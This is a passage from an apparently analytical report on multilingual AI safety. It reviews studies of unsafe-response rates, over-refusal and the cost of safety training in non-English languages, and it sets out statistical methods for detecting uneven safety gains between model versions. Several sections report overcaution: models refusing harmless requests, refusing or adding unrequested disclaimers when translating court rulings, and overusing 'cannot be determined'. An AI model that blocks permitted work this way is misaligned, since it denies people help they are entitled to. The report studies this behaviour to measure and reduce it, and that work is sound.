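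Training can also backfire by making a model more coherent in a language without making it safer, as happened with Qwen in Swahili. The training data contained no Swahili, and before training 87% of Qwen's Swahili replies were nonsensical or irrelevant, or showed that it hadn't understood. Afterwards that share was about 10 percentage points lower, and the share of unsafe replies had risen by about as much.

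### How far do the results repeat?

*How I Aligned Your Model* reports the widest training experiment, which used harmful and harmless prompts in 44 languages. It applied supervised fine-tuning and then DPO to models that already had some safety training. The table shows average rates (%) on a separate multilingual test.

| Model | Unsafe, before | Unsafe, after | Over-refusal, before | Over-refusal, after |
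|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3 | 1.4 | 10.3 | 6.3 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 2.3 | 1.3 | 23.2 | 6.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 5.3 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 19.8 |

Languages missing from the training data improved nearly as much as those in it. Developers may therefore not need safety examples in every language if the training covers enough others.

Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*. From a systematic review of 50 studies, they conclude that training methods bring only marginal gains when the pretraining data lacks the language, and that researchers have barely tested these methods in African languages. The second point is well founded, since the tests of MPO and of Yang and colleagues' method include only one sub-Saharan African language, Swahili, which has more online text than most other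 languages in the region.

The claim about marginal gains is less certain. The review summarizes studies without combining their results statistically, and its argument that pretraining is the main limit relies partly on Shen and colleagues. It also repeats the 99% figure for Singlish and says that distillation improved resistance to harmful prompts, but this happened in only two of the three student models, and only after filtering. The review provides stronger evidence that safety gaps recur across many languages than that training cannot repair them.

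### Over-refusal and the next version

Some repair methods raised over-refusal and others did not. In the table above, over-refusal rose sharply in Olmo and slightly in Llama, but fell in both Apertus models. The true rates may be lower, because human raters agreed with only 65% of the labels that marked prompts as harmless.

In the Singlish study, fine-tuning combined with KTO raised refusals of harmless prompts only from 0.2% to 1.0%, while DPO alone raised them to 69.4%. The DPO training used only harmful prompts, so the model could do well in training by refusing everything. Krasnodębska and colleagues also used DPO on harmful prompts alone. They tested general knowledge and fluency afterwards, but not whether the models refused harmless requests that looked harmful. The main tests of MPO also measured general ability but not over-refusal.

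None of these experiments checked whether a repair survived in the next version of the model. It might not, since seemingly sensible training weakened existing safety in the distillation study. Lemofouet and colleagues also describe an experiment in which training a model on harmless text in a new language made it less safe.

The two Apertus models come closest to a test across versions, but the researchers trained each one separately. The same data worked on both the old version and the new one, leaving each with an unsafe response rate of about 1.4%. A developer who keeps the data could repeat the safety training for each release, even if its effects do not carry over from one version to the next.

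## Do speakers of other languages pay more for safety training?

Safety training can make a model less helpful with harmless requests. A study of four open models found that this loss of helpfulness was greater in other languages than in English for Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5, about equal for Llama 3.3 and smaller for Qwen3.

A model's unsafe response rate can fall while the model becomes less helpful. It may give fewer harmful answers in Korean because it recognises harmful requests better, but also because it refuses more requests of every kind or gives less detailed answers. Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, according to earlier results summarised in *PowerBench* (2026). But models that answer many harmful requests can refuse harmless ones too. The three small models that Aziz and colleagues tested refused fewer than half of the harmful requests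 in low-resource languages, but still refused 9.8% of the harmless ones.

A model can also seem safer because it fails to answer properly. In the four smallest models in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, the rate of harmful answers was 64.3% in English and 52.7% in four lower-resource languages. In those languages, the models gave more evasive or unusable answers but did not refuse more often.

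Safety training can make models refuse harmless requests in English or in other languages. GPT-5.2 refused to complete neutral sentences only when they were in English, while Claude Fable 5 refused to explain everyday Iraqi words.

### Measuring the cost

A model may answer poorly in Thai because of its safety training or because it is bad at Thai. To separate the two causes, *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) compares each released model with a modified version that lacks the refusal direction. Both versions should be about equally good at Thai, so a difference in helpfulness should come from safety training.

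Both versions answered 300 harmless requests that look sensitive, such as how to "kill" a computer program. The requests came from two tests of over-refusal, XSTest and OR-Bench, and from a harder part of OR-Bench. GPT-4o translated them into Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. GPT-5-mini then judged which of the two answers was more helpful, with instructions not to reward caution.

The researchers define two quantities for each language L:

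safety cost in L = probability that the judge prefers the modified version's answer

difference from English = safety cost in L − safety cost in English

If the cost is 40% in Korean and 25% in English, the difference is 15 percentage points. At 50%, the two versions are equally helpful, so the released model in this example still gives the better answer more often in both languages. The measure is therefore more useful for comparing languages than for deciding whether safety training made a model worse.

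The table shows the cost in English (%), averaged over the three tests, and the difference from English in percentage points. A positive difference means a higher cost than in English.

| Model | Cost in English | Chinese | Vietnamese | Arabic | Korean | Thai | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.1 | −6.0 | +1.8 | +4.6 | +3.8 | −1.2 | +0.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 28.4 | +5.6 | +11.6 | +12.9 | +12.2 | +12.5 | +10.9 |
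| Gemma 3 27B | 17.5 | +16.1 | +20.1 | +19.3 | +20.1 | +21.1 | +19.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 57.4 | −1.8 | −10.4 | −13.3 | −13.6 | −12.4 | −10.3 |

Yoon and colleagues conclude that safety training consistently has a higher cost for speakers of other languages than for English speakers, but this is true of only two of the four models. With 300 requests per language, differences of less than about six points could be due to chance, and all of Llama's differences are that small. Gemma's are much too large to be due to chance. But Gemma's average cost in the other five languages was 36.8%, so the judge still preferred the released model's answers more often than not.

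The paper also reports that the gap widens in languages with less text. That calculation ignores the direction of the gap, so it counts differences in a language's favor, as with Qwen3, as disadvantages. With the signs kept, the average difference across the four models is 3.5 points for Chinese, 5.0 for Thai and between 5.6 and 5.9 for the other three languages. Thai has the least text of the five by the paper's classification, so the gap does not widen steadily as the amount of text falls.

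From Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, the next generation, the penalty from safety training rose by 29 points in English and by about 8 in the other languages, which reversed the gap. The older model is more than twice as large, so size may explain some of the change. The Qwen3 figures in the table are for a mode in which the model answers without reasoning first. In what appear to be the results with reasoning, the mean difference from English is only about −1 point.

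### Weaker protection at a higher cost

Yoon and colleagues plotted the effects of safety training in each language. The horizontal axis shows the safety gain, which is the modified version's unsafe response rate on MultiJail minus the released model's. The vertical axis shows the safety cost, or the helpfulness lost. For languages above and to the left of English, the model gained less safety and lost more helpfulness than it did in English, which the paper calls a "double penalty".

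In Llama 3.3, for example, safety training cut unsafe answers by about 18 points in Arabic and 23 in English, while the cost was 54.7% in Arabic and 50.1% in English.

The paper says that most of the non-English results fall in this zone, but only nine of the 20 in its tables do: four for Gemma, three for Llama and two for Qwen2.5. None of the nine combines a much higher cost with a much smaller safety gain. Gemma's costs were 16 to 20 points higher than in English, but its safety gains were at most 2.2 points lower, or seven of MultiJail's 315 requests. Llama's safety gains were up to 5.7 points lower, but its costs were less than 5 points higher.

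A smaller safety gain doesn't always mean that the released model is less safe. Qwen2.5 gave unsafe answers to 3.2% of harmful requests in Thai and 6.7% in English, yet Thai counts as having weaker protection because its safety gain was smaller. The modified version was also safer in Thai than in English, so safety training had less to improve.

The same figures show that safety training cut Qwen3's unsafe response rate by at least 65 percentage points in every language. This casts doubt on Yoon and colleagues' explanation that the training had only small downsides outside English because Qwen3's safety mechanisms failed to engage. The released model's unsafe response rate was 6.7% in English, 10.2% in Korean and between 3.5% and 7.9% in the other languages.

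Yoon and colleagues single out Thai in Llama 3.3 as an exception, with a slightly larger safety gain than English and a slightly larger increase in over-refusal. The table also shows a larger safety gain, but the overall increase in over-refusal is 1.2 points smaller than in English. The increase was larger than in English on XSTest and OR-Bench but 14 points smaller on the harder test. The researchers suggest that Thai did well because it is the only one of the five languages that Llama officially supports. That could explain the safety gain, but Chinese has no official support and had an even smaller increase in over-refusal.

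### Losses without a refusal

Refusals explain most of the performance lost to safety training on the hardest requests. On that test, the released Gemma refused 22% of harmless requests in English and between 33% and 53% in the other languages, while the modified version refused none.

On the two easier tests, much of the cost came from answers that were not refusals. Gemma refused fewer XSTest requests in Korean (11%) than in English (15%), but its cost was higher in Korean (38.2% versus 21.0%). Counting only refusals would have made Korean speakers seem better off.

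To find out what was worse about the answers, Yoon and colleagues took pairs in which neither version refused and had GPT-4.1 classify the judge's reasons. The most common reasons were how practical and complete an answer was. They conclude that safety training makes answers less informative. However, the reasons cover wins by either version, and the released Gemma won more comparisons than it lost. The reasons therefore show which qualities the judge valued, but not whether safety training reduced them.

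One published example compares two checklists for testing security cameras. The judge slightly preferred the modified version's list because it was more comprehensive. Two answers from the same model could easily differ by that much, so a single pair is weak evidence, and the argument for hidden losses depends on the averages.

Refusal counts can miss a loss of helpfulness in closed models too. On the test of social bias, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 overused "cannot be determined", as Opus 4.8 had. When the passage contained the answer, Sonnet 5 was right 72.4% of the time, down from 88.1% for Sonnet 4.6. Claude Fable 5.1 refused none of the harmless requests in Anthropic's seven-language test without a system prompt, and 0.34% with the consumer site's prompt, Anthropic reports. Refusals were rare on that test, but Fable 5.1's answers could still be less complete in Hindi than in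 English.

Unwanted warnings are another drawback of safety training. Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, asked open models to translate and summarise Swiss court rulings about violent and sexual crimes, which is routine work for court staff. The table shows how often (%) the models refused to translate or added a disclaimer, by target language. It leaves out models that rarely or never did so.

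| Model and behaviour | German | French | Italian | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3, refusals | 1.9 | 13.6 | 4.6 | 5.4 |
| GPT-OSS, refusals | 6.6 | 8.2 | 9.0 | 4.4 |
| Llama 3.3, disclaimers | 11.7 | 8.7 | 4.5 | 12.8 |
| Apertus, disclaimers | 3.9 | 5.7 | 2.3 | 20.4 |
| Gemma 4, disclaimers | 21.4 | 23.4 | 20.2 | 41.2 |

All three models that added disclaimers did so most often in English, but Llama refused most often in French and GPT-OSS in Italian. All four languages have plenty of text online, so a shortage of text probably doesn't explain these differences. Which language is most affected seems to depend on the model and on whether one measures disclaimers or refusals.

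### How well does the result hold up?

The judge model is probably not the main problem. One native speaker each of English, Korean and Chinese compared about 100 pairs of answers. When neither the speaker nor the judge called a tie, they picked the same winner 88% to 93% of the time. A stronger judge, GPT-5.2, ranked the languages in the same order but found somewhat smaller gaps. The gap between Korean and English, for example, fell from 12.7 to 10.5 points. No native speakers checked the verdicts in Arabic, Thai or Vietnamese.

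Poor translation is also an unlikely cause. Of the five languages, Chinese had the lowest translation quality scores, yet it had the smallest difference from English in both Gemma and Qwen2.5. Native speakers rated samples of the Korean and Chinese prompts at about 4.8 out of 5 for faithfulness. However, half of the XSTest prompts rely on words with two meanings or on figurative language, and another language may not have a word as violent as "kill" for closing a program.

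A more serious concern is that the modified models only stand in for models that never had safety training. Removing the refusal direction can change other things, and Gemma's average score on ordinary multilingual tests fell from 66.0 to 62.2. The drop was slightly smaller in English than in the other languages, so it would tend to hide a greater downside of safety training in those languages, not create a false one.

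Answer length could have the opposite effect. The modified Gemma's answers were typically about 0.7 times as long as the released model's in English, but about equally long in the other languages. If short answers lost more comparisons, safety training would seem to make English answers only slightly worse, partly because the modification had damaged them. When the researchers kept only pairs of similar length, the mean difference fell from 19.3 to 13.3 points for Gemma and from 10.9 to 8.0 for Qwen2.5. This also removed most refusals, which tend to be short, so the remaining gap probably comes mainly from pairs in which both versions answered.

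A test with 300 ordinary requests supports the same conclusion. These requests don't look sensitive, so any gap caused by safety training should mostly disappear. Qwen2.5's gap fell to −0.1 points and Gemma's to 6.2, so about a third of Gemma's original gap seems to have some other cause.

The modification of Llama may have been incomplete. The modified version gave unsafe answers to only 30.5% of harmful requests in English, compared with 83.8% for the modified Gemma. If two versions behave alike, each will win about half of the comparisons in every language, so Llama's small differences are weak evidence that its safety training has the same drawbacks for everyone.

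Yoon and colleagues also tested their method without removing anything. They trained two models from Qwen3-8B-Base, which had only been pretrained, on the same 60,000 ordinary instructions in six languages. One model also received 20,000 more of these instructions, while the other received 20,000 safety examples in English.

In the trained pair, the safety cost was 57.9% in English and between 39.5% and 43.8% in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic and Thai. (The researchers left out Korean because the small models wrote garbled Korean.) English also had the highest safety cost in the modified Qwen3 32B, but Chinese was only 1.8 points lower there, compared with 16.4 points lower in the trained pair. Yoon and colleagues attribute this difference to heavier safety training in Chinese in the released model.

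This replication supports the method but not the paper's main conclusion, because safety training had the largest downsides for English speakers. That is a plausible result of doing safety training only in English, which may have little effect, good or bad, in other languages.

Figures below 50% also mean that the judge preferred the safety-trained model in all four of the other languages. This may be because its safety examples contained fuller answers than the ordinary instructions they replaced, which would have little to do with safety. Repeating the experiment with a Gemma base model and safety examples in all six languages would better test the main conclusion.

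### What Claude emphasises in different languages

Models can also differ between languages in tone and emphasis. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, analyses 309,815 conversations in which users gave Claude a subjective task. The sample includes about 5,000 conversations for each of three models in each of 20 languages.

A Claude model checked each conversation for 339 values that Claude's replies might express, such as encouragement or accuracy. The researchers then used a statistical method to reduce these to four scales, based on which values tended to appear together. They controlled for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed.

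| Scale | Leaned towards the first | Leaned towards the second |
|---|---|---|
| Deference or caution | Arabic | English |
| Warmth or rigour | Hindi, Arabic | English, Russian |
| Depth or brevity | English | Arabic |
| Candour or execution (a polished, confident result) | Dutch | Indonesian |

These differences could affect the quality of advice. In Anthropic's example, two people ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and get different impressions of how good it is. An Arabic speaker may also get a shorter answer with fewer warnings than an English speaker.

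The study cannot show that safety training causes this, because it includes no model without such training. Anthropic suggests that the amount and type of training data may differ between languages, or that Claude may be following different conversational norms. Anthropic does not yet know how much of the variation is desirable.

In Anthropic's safety tests, Opus 4.6, one of the three models in the study, was more cautious in Arabic than in English. The study's results therefore don't mean that Claude is less safe in Arabic, and a deferential tone in everyday conversation is a poor guide to how a model handles dangerous requests.

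The differences are also modest. The four scales capture only about 15% of the variation between conversations that remained after the controls. Languages differed least on deference versus caution and on depth versus brevity, the two scales most relevant to safety and its drawbacks. The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* reports that Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models in the study, assigned the labels. Anthropic checked Sonnet's labels on 800 conversations translated into eight languages but could not rule out bias. If Sonnet tends to label polite Hindi phrases as warm, some of the difference would come from the labelling.

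## How can an uneven gain be detected before release?

A developer can detect an uneven gain by giving the old and new versions of a model the same requests in English and in other languages, then estimating how much the safety gap between English and each other language has changed. The best time to do this is before release, when the developer has both versions. Each estimate combines four rates, one for each version in each of the two languages. These rates are hard to make comparable and precise, since detecting a small change in the gap can take thousands of prompts.

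### When can two failure rates be compared?

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) state in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the success rates of attacks on AI models can be compared only if the rates describe quantities worth comparing and each rate measures its quantity accurately. The same conditions apply to unsafe response rates.

One published comparison they examined fails the first condition. It reported success rates of 89% for one attack method and 31% for another. For the first method, the researchers generated 392 answers to each request and graded the one that looked most harmful. For the second, they graded a single answer. If every answer has a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 will be harmful about 98% of the time, so the counting rule alone could produce a large difference in success rates.

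A multilingual test can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a model answers any harmful prompt unsafely 5% of the time, in both English and Swahili. If a developer asks each prompt once in English and five times in Swahili, and counts a Swahili prompt as unsafe when any of the five answers is unsafe, they will measure a rate of about 5% in English and 23% in Swahili.

The test requests also have to be harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten prompts that another study had classed as prohibited political activity. Answering one of them would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly would not have, and the other seven were borderline. A test with prompts like these can make a model look unsafe for helpfully answering requests that break no rule.

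### Choosing the populations

The developer first decides which languages, dialects and subjects to test, based on expected use and how severe the harm could be. The developer can start with usage records, but these understate demand in languages the current model handles badly, because people who get poor answers stop asking.

When deciding which languages to test most, the severity of a possible harm can matter more than the number of users. Someone who wants help with a weapon can choose any language the model understands, so a language with few users may need as much testing as English. In conversations about self-harm, the person at risk is usually the user, so a language with more users deserves more testing.

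The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by AI developers, makes a similar distinction in its July 2026 brief on weapons and cyberattacks. It suggests full testing in high-priority languages, basic testing in more, and a minimum safety standard for low-resource ones. For tests that imitate attackers, it recommends covering more languages than ordinary use would justify.

Severe harms are often rare, so a test without failures is weak evidence of safety. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a model with an unsafe response rate of 1% has a 5% chance of passing 299 independent prompts without a failure. By the same arithmetic, at a rate of 0.1% it would take about 3,000 prompts to reduce the chance of passing to 5%. Passing 520 prompts without a failure would barely distinguish a rate of 0.1% from 0.05%, since that result is 77% as likely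 at the higher rate as at the lower one.

A test that better separates safe models from unsafe ones helps more than a longer list of prompts. In one of Kaur's invented examples, a testing procedure has a 90% chance of exposing an unsafe model and a 10% chance of drawing a harmful answer from an acceptably safe one. A single run that draws no harmful answer gives as much evidence of safety as roughly 4,400 ordinary prompts. For the most serious subjects, a few skilled testers who speak the language may therefore be more useful than thousands of translated questions.

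### Writing the prompts

The test needs two sets of prompts. For the first, native speakers translate and adapt prompts so that the same request exists in every language. For the second, native speakers write prompts from scratch about local harms. These have no English counterpart, but the developer can still run them on the old and new versions of the model to see whether the new one does better.

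The largest public trial of this kind of work is the *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*, published in January 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes. Teams from eight countries and the European Union translated more than 6,000 prompts for tests in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili (Swahili), Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to override a model's instructions.

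The exercise tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, mostly in early 2025. Both are now old, and neither was compared with its successor, so the results can't show whether gains were uneven. The lessons about method are more useful than the results.

Translating some prompts did not make them comparable. The Canadian team translated its prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but graded the answers by Canadian law. One prompt about copyright involved *The Waste Land*, which entered the public domain in Canada in 2016, so the request was no longer harmful there. The team also used formal Farsi, although people may write to a chatbot in informal Farsi, which differs substantially. A developer could avoid both problems by choosing the country and writing style for each population before translating the prompts.

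The developer should also keep the prompts out of training data. If the English prompts leak into it but the Swahili ones don't, the new version may seem to improve more in English only because it was trained on the test questions. The Frontier Model Forum recommends protected test sets that developers renew regularly. After each renewal, the developer has to run the old version on the new prompts too, since its earlier score came from a different test.

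### Sorting the answers

Developers should sort answers to harmful requests into four groups: refusals, other safe answers, unsafe answers, and incoherent or off-topic answers. They also need to test harmless requests that look sensitive, in the same languages, to measure over-refusal. Without these separate counts, a new version could seem safer because it refuses more often, or less safe because it has become more fluent.

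Suppose the old version of a model responds to 100 harmful requests in Swahili with 20 unsafe answers and 30 incoherent ones, and the new version responds with 22 unsafe answers and 5 incoherent ones. The unsafe response rate has risen from 20% to 22%, but among coherent answers it has fallen from 29% to 23%. The overall rate matters for how much harm the model could do, but the rate among coherent answers is a better clue to whether its safety training has improved in Swahili.

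Some answers are safe only because the model misunderstood the question. In the joint exercise, a model received a coded question in French that its instructions told it not to answer in depth. It decoded the question incorrectly, and the graders had to accept the result. A new version that decodes such questions correctly may start to answer them in depth, and so fail.

Testers also need to record the language of each answer. One of the two models answered half of the Cantonese prompts entirely in English and another 42% in Mandarin. The Japanese team found that 62% of the answers to one set of prompts were in English. If a new version starts answering in Japanese, the judge model will be grading different text, and the measured rate could change even if the model is no more or less safe.

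The developer should run the whole test twice, once on the model alone and once on the finished product with its system prompt and classifiers. The Frontier Model Forum recommends separate tests because the same failure could come from the model or from the safeguards around it, and each would need a different fix.

### Checking the judge in every language

With tens of thousands of answers, a developer will need a judge model. The judge's measured rate depends on its errors as well as on the model's behaviour:

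measured rate = c × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

Here c is the share of unsafe answers that the judge catches, and f is the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models are both unsafe 50% of the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet the measured rates are 60% and 46%. These figures follow if c is 90% and f is 30% for one model, while c is 76% and f is 16% for the other. Equal accuracy is therefore not enough, because the judge must have the same c and the same f for both models.

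In the joint exercise, native speakers and the judge disagreed on more than 5% of verdicts in six of the ten languages.

| Language | Disagreement between judge and humans |
|---|---|
| Korean | 6.7% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 10.6% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Japanese | 18.9% |

The judge's most common error was accepting answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful content. In Farsi, it missed refusals that came later in the answer. These are common because Farsi speakers may find a blunt refusal impolite.

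The Japanese team published detailed counts for 400 answers from each model.

| Japanese answers | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable according to humans | 81 (20.3%) | 30 (7.5%) |
| Unacceptable according to the judge | 41 (10.3%) | 11 (2.8%) |
| Refusals according to humans | 152 | 224 |
| Refusals according to the judge | 67 | 150 |

The judge caught about half of the unacceptable answers from Model 1 and little more than a third of those from Model 2. If Model 1 were the old version and Model 2 the new one, the unsafe response rate would have fallen by 12.8 points in the human ratings but only 7.5 in the judge's. If the judge graded English perfectly, a model that had improved equally in both languages would then seem to have improved about 5 points less in Japanese.

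The judge never flagged an answer that the Japanese graders accepted. It may be less accurate than this suggests, because the graders could see its verdicts and the model's name, and may have deferred to the judge in doubtful cases. Hiding both from the graders would make the check more reliable.

Human graders' standards can also differ between languages. In one case, two graders saw answers with similar content, but only the French grader thought the details were specific enough to help someone break the law. A Korean reviewer changed some verdicts on a second reading. Having two people grade each answer, and bilingual graders mark a shared sample in both languages, would show how much of a gap comes from differences between graders.

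Once native speakers have measured c and f, the developer can turn the equation around:

true rate = (measured rate − f) / (c − f)

In the earlier example of an unreliable judge in Swahili, the measured rate was 22%, c was 0.85 and f was 0.15. The formula gives (0.22 − 0.15)/0.70, or 10%, which was the true rate. However, dividing by 0.70 also enlarges the random error by about 43%, and the result is less certain still because c and f are estimates. Improving the judge may be cheaper than collecting enough prompts to make up for its errors.

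The developer should estimate c and f separately for each version in each language, so comparing two versions in two languages takes four estimates of each. Chouldechova and colleagues report that two judges often mistook a particular kind of safe answer from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models. A new version that answers in a new style could cause similar errors. If a model rarely gives unsafe answers, a random sample of a few hundred answers will contain too few unsafe ones to estimate c. The graders should then see extra answers that the judge flagged and a large sample of those it passed.

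A second judge model is a poor substitute for native speakers. Krasnodębska and colleagues compared three models as judges of prompts in 12 European languages and found that the models gave the same label more than 90% of the time. But the researchers had designed nearly all the prompts to be harmful. Two judges that each labelled a random 95% of the prompts unsafe would also agree more than 90% of the time.

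### How many prompts?

The number of prompts needed depends on the size of the change the developer wants to detect and on the scale used to measure it. In the example from the start, the unsafe response rate falls from 10% to 2% in English and from 30% to 20% in a second language, so the gap between them narrows from 20 to 18 percentage points but widens in log-odds.

A common standard is a 5% significance level with 80% power. This means that the test has a 5% chance of reporting a change when there is none and an 80% chance of detecting a real change of the chosen size. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for comparing two models on one test. Extended to two versions in two languages, which make four cells, it becomes

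n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / D²

where n is the number of independent prompts in each cell, D is the change in the gap, and V adds up the random variation from the four cells. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the bell curve and correspond to 5% significance and 80% power.

In percentage points, a cell with an unsafe response rate of p contributes p(1 − p) to V:

V = 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.02 × 0.98 + 0.30 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.4796

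In log-odds, each cell contributes 1/[p(1 − p)] instead, so V is 11.1 + 51.0 + 4.8 + 6.3, or about 73.1.

| Scale | Change in the gap | V | Prompts per cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | −0.02 | 0.4796 | about 9,400 |
| Log-odds | +1.16 | 73.1 | about 430 |

The percentage-point test needs more than 20 times as many prompts because the two languages improved by nearly the same number of points, 8 and 10. If the second language had stayed at 30%, the gap would have widened by 8 points, and about 650 prompts per cell would have been enough to detect the difference.

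With 430 prompts per cell, the developer would probably conclude that the gap had widened in log-odds. The estimate in percentage points would have a margin of error of about 6.5 points, far too wide to show that the gap had narrowed by 2 points. A developer who picked the scale after seeing the results could report whichever conclusion looked better, so developers should choose the scale beforehand.

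The figure of 430 is also a bare minimum. At a rate of 2%, 430 English prompts would produce about nine unsafe answers, and a difference of one or two would noticeably change the log-odds. The formula is only approximate for such small counts, so a simulation or a larger test would be more reliable.

Existing test sets can detect only large changes. With MultiJail's 315 prompts, a developer could reliably detect a change of about 11 points in the gap at these rates, if the prompts were statistically independent. The public test set from Krasnodębska and colleagues has 1,400 prompts in each of its 12 languages, which would lower the smallest reliably detectable change to about 5 points.

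### Matched prompts and repeated answers

Matched prompts reduce the number needed, because requests that are difficult in one language or version tend to be difficult in the others. The developer can score an unsafe answer as 1 and a safe one as 0, calculate the change in the gap for each prompt, and average the results. Much of the shared difficulty cancels out, so these differences vary less than they would if the four cells were unrelated. If the correlation between scores is 0.2 for every pair of cells, V falls from 0.48 to 0.39 and the number of prompts needed falls from about 9,400 to 7,600.

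Repeating the same prompt helps less than adding new ones. Scores vary because some prompts are harder than others and because the model does not always give the same answer to the same prompt. Repeating a prompt averages out only the second kind of variation. Miller points out that further repeats are almost useless once differences between prompts account for most of the remaining variation.

Suppose each kind of variation contributes half of V in the example. With ten answers to every prompt, the developer would need about 5,200 independent prompts per cell instead of 9,400, but would have to generate and grade 52,000 answers per cell. Even with unlimited answers to each prompt, the developer would need about 4,700 prompts per cell.

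Treating ten answers to each of 940 prompts as 9,400 independent prompts would be a serious mistake. It would make the standard error, the typical size of the random error, appear to be 0.7 percentage points when it was really about 1.7. Collecting a few answers to each prompt is still worthwhile, especially in low-resource languages, where answers to the same prompt vary more.

Translations of the same prompt are not independent, so treating them as independent can understate the uncertainty in an average over several languages. Miller gives the example of MGSM, a test whose 2,500 questions are 250 maths problems in several languages. On real results, the standard error was 0.86 points when all 2,500 questions were counted as independent and 1.62 points when the translations of each problem were grouped.

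*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40% to 60% too small. The paper's own method includes a null test, which compares two sets of answers from the same model. Because the model is the same, any apparent change in a gap must come from chance or a fault in the test. The developer can also include a model deliberately made worse in one language, to confirm that the test detects the decline.

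A result that is not statistically significant does not show that the gain was even. If the estimated change in the gap is 1 point, with a 95% interval from −5 to 7, the data are consistent with the gap widening by 7 points or narrowing by 5. To claim an even gain, the developer should choose a margin in advance, such as 2 points, and show that the whole interval lies between −2 and 2 points.

### Many languages at once

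A test in many languages is likely to produce false alarms. If a developer compares 20 languages with English at the 5% level and no gap has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64% when the comparisons are independent. If the developer also splits each language into 16 policy areas, there are 320 comparisons, about 16 of which would look significant by chance.

One common correction, Holm's method, limits the chance of any false alarm to 5%. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, where a p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme if nothing had changed. With 20 comparisons, the smallest must be below 0.05/20, the next below 0.05/19 and so on, and the method stops at the first p-value that misses its threshold. Another common correction, the Benjamini-Hochberg method, is more lenient and aims to keep false alarms to about 5% of the languages it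 flags.

If the four smallest p-values among 20 languages are 0.001, 0.004, 0.007 and 0.03, Holm's method flags only the first language, while Benjamini-Hochberg flags the first three. Benjamini-Hochberg is usually the better screen before a release, because a false alarm leads to some extra testing, while a missed problem reaches the public. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, can apply either method to every comparison, including those its user might prefer not to report.

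The strict method also requires more prompts. Detecting the 2-point change at a significance level of 0.05/20 would take about 17,900 prompts per cell, compared with 9,400 when testing only one language.

Pooling makes small samples more useful. In a pooled model, each language's estimate moves towards the average for all languages, and the noisiest estimates move furthest. Suppose the gap widened by 1 point on average, and the true changes typically differ from this average by about 2 points. If the measured gap for Igbo widened by 7 points, with a standard error of 3, the pooled estimate is about 2.8 points. With a standard error of 1, it would be 5.8.

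The pooled estimate is the better guess if Igbo resembles the other languages, but pooling can hide the problem if Igbo is an exception. The languages most likely to be exceptions are often those with the fewest prompts, so the developer should publish both the pooled and unpooled estimates and collect more prompts wherever the two differ widely.

### A rule based on the worst-served population

A developer also has to decide what result would stop a release. A threshold for the average score would not protect the group the model serves worst. Yong and colleagues recommend that developers report the lowest score of any language as well as the average. They point to Vicuna, an early chat model whose harmlessness score averaged 69.3 across ten languages but was 18.4 in Bengali.

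The usual objection to judging a model by its worst language is that the lowest score is noisy. Suppose a model has a true unsafe response rate of 5% in all 20 languages and the developer tests 300 independent prompts in each. The worst language will typically show a rate of about 7.5% by chance. Testing more languages tends to push that rate higher, so a crude rule based on the worst score would penalize developers for testing more widely.

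A developer can detect an uneven gain by testing in two stages. The first stage covers every language and flags those that may have got worse. The second tests the flagged languages with fresh prompts, and the developer bases the decision on those results alone. A language that looked bad by luck will usually return to normal in the second test. Larger samples also reduce the effect of luck. With 3,000 prompts in each language instead of 300, the worst of the 20 languages would typically show about 5.8%.

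The rule should then apply to the margin of error as well as the estimate. For example, the developer could release the new version only if a one-sided 95% confidence limit rules out a rise of more than 3 points in the unsafe response rate for any population. Small tests would usually fail because their margins would be wide, which removes the incentive to test as little as possible. If the rate in a language stayed at 20%, the developer would need about 2,200 independent prompts per version for an 80% chance of passing, or fewer if both versions got the same prompts.

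The rule should cover changes in each population's own rate as well as in its gap with English. If it covered only gaps, a model that had become less safe in English and stayed the same everywhere else would pass.

Some languages will never have 2,200 good prompts, and one bad result could delay a model that is safer for almost everyone else. To avoid that delay, the developer could release the new model but keep the old version for requests in the affected language, much as Anthropic already sends some risky requests to an older model. The developer could at least warn users about languages it has not tested, as Yong and colleagues suggest for languages without safety training.

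### What developers and researchers do now

Google's and Anthropic's published tests fall short of this standard. Google does not name the languages it tested or give the rates. Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview comes closest. It gives rates in seven languages for both the old and the new model, but it covers no low-resource languages and does not report dialects separately.

Later summaries can be less informative. In its summary for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic writes that the model performs comparably to Opus 4.8 on safeguards and harmlessness. This comparison would not reveal a decline in one language.

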